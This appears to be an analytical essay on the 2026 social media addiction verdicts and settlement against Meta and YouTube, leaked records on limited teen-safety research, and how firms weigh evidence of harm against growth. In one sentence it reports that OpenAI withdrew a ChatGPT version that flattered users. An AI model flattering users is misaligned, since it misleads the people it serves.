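Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on March 25, 2026, a day after a New Mexico verdict that campaigners also welcomed. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

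The larger federal trial in Oakland ended in August without a verdict when Meta settled about a week in, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue. It had called the states' demand for more than a trillion dollars "unmoored", according to Law360's *Meta Pans States' Bid For $1.4T In Social Media Addiction MDL*. The Associated Press reports that Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as like counts. Instagram's own research had already found that hiding like counts slightly reduced negative social comparison.

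Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified the day before the settlement that fewer people had used a 2021 feature for managing teenagers' time than he had hoped, and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). AFP's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026) reports that he also admitted promoting new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how little people used them. While the company was advertising this remedy, it had usage figures that were an early sign the remedy was failing.

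Mosseri also said it was news to him that Instagram employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety, Bell reported in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (2026). Staff may have wanted to spare a busy executive weak findings, or to keep him from knowing things that a court could later hold against the company, and his answer doesn't show which. At least one warning did reach him in 2021, when Arturo Béjar told him about Instagram's survey of bad experiences.

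Meta denied designing its platforms to hook children, and its lawyers argued that it had recognized the risk of overuse and tried to address it. Instagram's chief, Mosseri, defended the platform's safety record and objected to the opposing lawyer's emphasis on the low usage numbers, according to ABC7 New York's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

The documents made public in October concern studies that might never have produced a warning. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes researchers who complained that the legal department was "trying to block or redesign" a study of young people's emotional development with the University of Chicago. They asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" They also understood that lawyers would not approve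 any study that followed the same people over time.

Such studies are one of the few ways to tell whether heavy use comes before or after distress. The messages show how the researchers understood the lawyers' position, but not the lawyers' own reasons. O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, is a critic of industry influence on science, so her selection of messages is not neutral, but they are still unusually direct evidence.

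*It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) lists Meta's plans to "greatly shape" the questions in a National Academies study of social media and young people. If that failed, Meta would work with another group and make sure the study did not evaluate particular product features. O'Connor says that Meta had copied lawyers on risky messages to keep them confidential, and that the judge rejected this tactic.

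Minutes from March 2023 also record a goal of getting academics to disavow the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who links social media to worse mental health among teenagers. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes The Guardian as saying it is not clear whether Meta acted on these ideas. Heer's *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (2026) reports that two academics named in the coverage, Candice Odgers and Andrew Gelman, say Meta never approached them about this.

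The Meta analyst who testified in Tennessee defended secrecy more reasonably, arguing that outsiders misread leaked research. Newspapers and campaigners did sometimes quote the "one in three" finding about teenage girls without its context. But Meta corrected that misreading by publishing more of the numbers. The risk of misreading is a reason to keep a study private, but not a reason to avoid doing it.

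### Why warnings did not lead to changes

If growth targets were the main obstacle, firms would act when a fix had little effect on those targets and hesitate when it threatened them. Much of the record fits this pattern. Facebook chose a weaker demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world" because the stronger one reduced sessions, and Meta limited how much revenue its scam team could cost the company.

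Google had a financial reason to halve its mobile ad load. Its experiments had shown that poor ads reduced later clicks, so the harm to users also threatened future revenue. A teenager's distress, by contrast, may never affect a company's revenue. Growth targets are a weaker explanation for Facebook's refusal in 2019 to reduce the weight of angry reactions. The later cut did not reduce activity, though managers may have feared that it would.

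Uncertainty about cause was a real difficulty in the research on teenagers. Several scholars, including boyd (2026) in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, dispute Haidt's claims and say Meta had nothing to do with their disagreement. Instagram's study of content related to eating disorders could not establish whether the posts caused distress or distressed teenagers sought them out.

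But a company held back mainly by uncertainty should welcome studies that would reduce it, and the messages about the University of Chicago suggest the opposite. Uncertainty also cannot explain why companies held back on the scam ads or on the severe loan errors that the mortgage lender New Century's own staff had found. Those problems could be identified without understanding adolescent psychology.

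An unequal burden of proof fits more of the cases, with firms requiring stronger evidence to stop or undo a change than to launch it. OpenAI gave good test results more weight than expert testers' impression that the new version of ChatGPT was slightly off. Facebook launched its 2018 ranking without requiring evidence that it would not make publishers and political parties more hostile. When staff wanted to undo part of it, they had to avoid any material loss in "meaningful social interactions", which the ranking was designed to increase. Once a harmful change is live, it becomes the baseline, and the repair has to pass the launch review as a new change.

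Harm is especially hard to prove when only surveys can measure it. Suppose a change lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, and the company gets 10,000 survey answers per group. A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would block the change about one time in ten, while a modest rise in clicks would be clearly significant.

Firms sometimes acted without much proof when users could see the problem. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days, and Apple Card's bank almost immediately dropped its six-month wait for appeals. Public embarrassment seems to have led firms to accept less proof than they required for internal warnings.

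Legal risk is a better explanation for why studies are missing than for why firms ignored the ones they had. Facebook's staff wrote frankly about angry comments in 2018, well before the 2021 leak and the lawsuits that followed, yet the company still took about two years to make the main fixes. Since then, the legal danger of putting such findings in writing has become much more obvious. The highest court in Washington, D.C., refused to cancel orders for Meta to disclose communications about research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. A federal judge called the number of Meta's requests to keep evidence sealed "shocking", as Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports.

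Written findings hurt a company most when it has ignored them. If it acted promptly, the same documents would support the defense that Meta tried to make in Oakland. A cautious lawyer could overlook this and conclude that running no studies is safest.

### Who decides, by what limit, and who can check

The evidence on remedies comes mostly from observing existing arrangements, which is weaker than an experiment. Alcain and colleagues recommend a central board that states in advance how much loss it will accept. Airbnb's reviews, which bring in the teams whose metrics would suffer, stopped about one in five flagged changes. But no team represents users at such a review unless the company creates one.

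Naming a decision-maker helps little if that person is responsible for growth. New Century's head of lending cut the budget of the auditors who had criticized his operation. At Meta, the staff who wanted to close accounts running banned ads first checked that colleagues in charge of ad growth did not object.

Rydberg recommends setting guardrails before a test because people who have already seen the results will explain away any decline. Spotify makes some guardrails compulsory, including core engagement and app stability. It also suggests watching how often users contact customer support or uninstall the app. These measures are useful because complaints can rise well before retention falls.

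A fixed threshold protects only the metric it applies to. Meta's scam team had a clear limit, but it protected revenue. Rydberg also says that a failed guardrail should start an investigation and leave the decision to people. That is sensible for borderline results, though a team under pressure may excuse every failure. If a company recorded who accepted each failure and why, it could later check how often those exceptions were mistakes.

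Outsiders can find problems that nobody inside a company was responsible for finding. Researchers who bought their own ads showed that Meta's correction for housing ads reduced how many people saw them. The reviewer Meta paid didn't have the data to detect this. Courts have forced companies to release far more material, but years late, and they depend heavily on what employees wrote down. A company can avoid a damaging memo by not commissioning the study, but it still needs records of what it showed to whom in order to run a feed. Researchers who get access to those records under Europe's Digital Services Act could do some of the studies that the company chose not to do.
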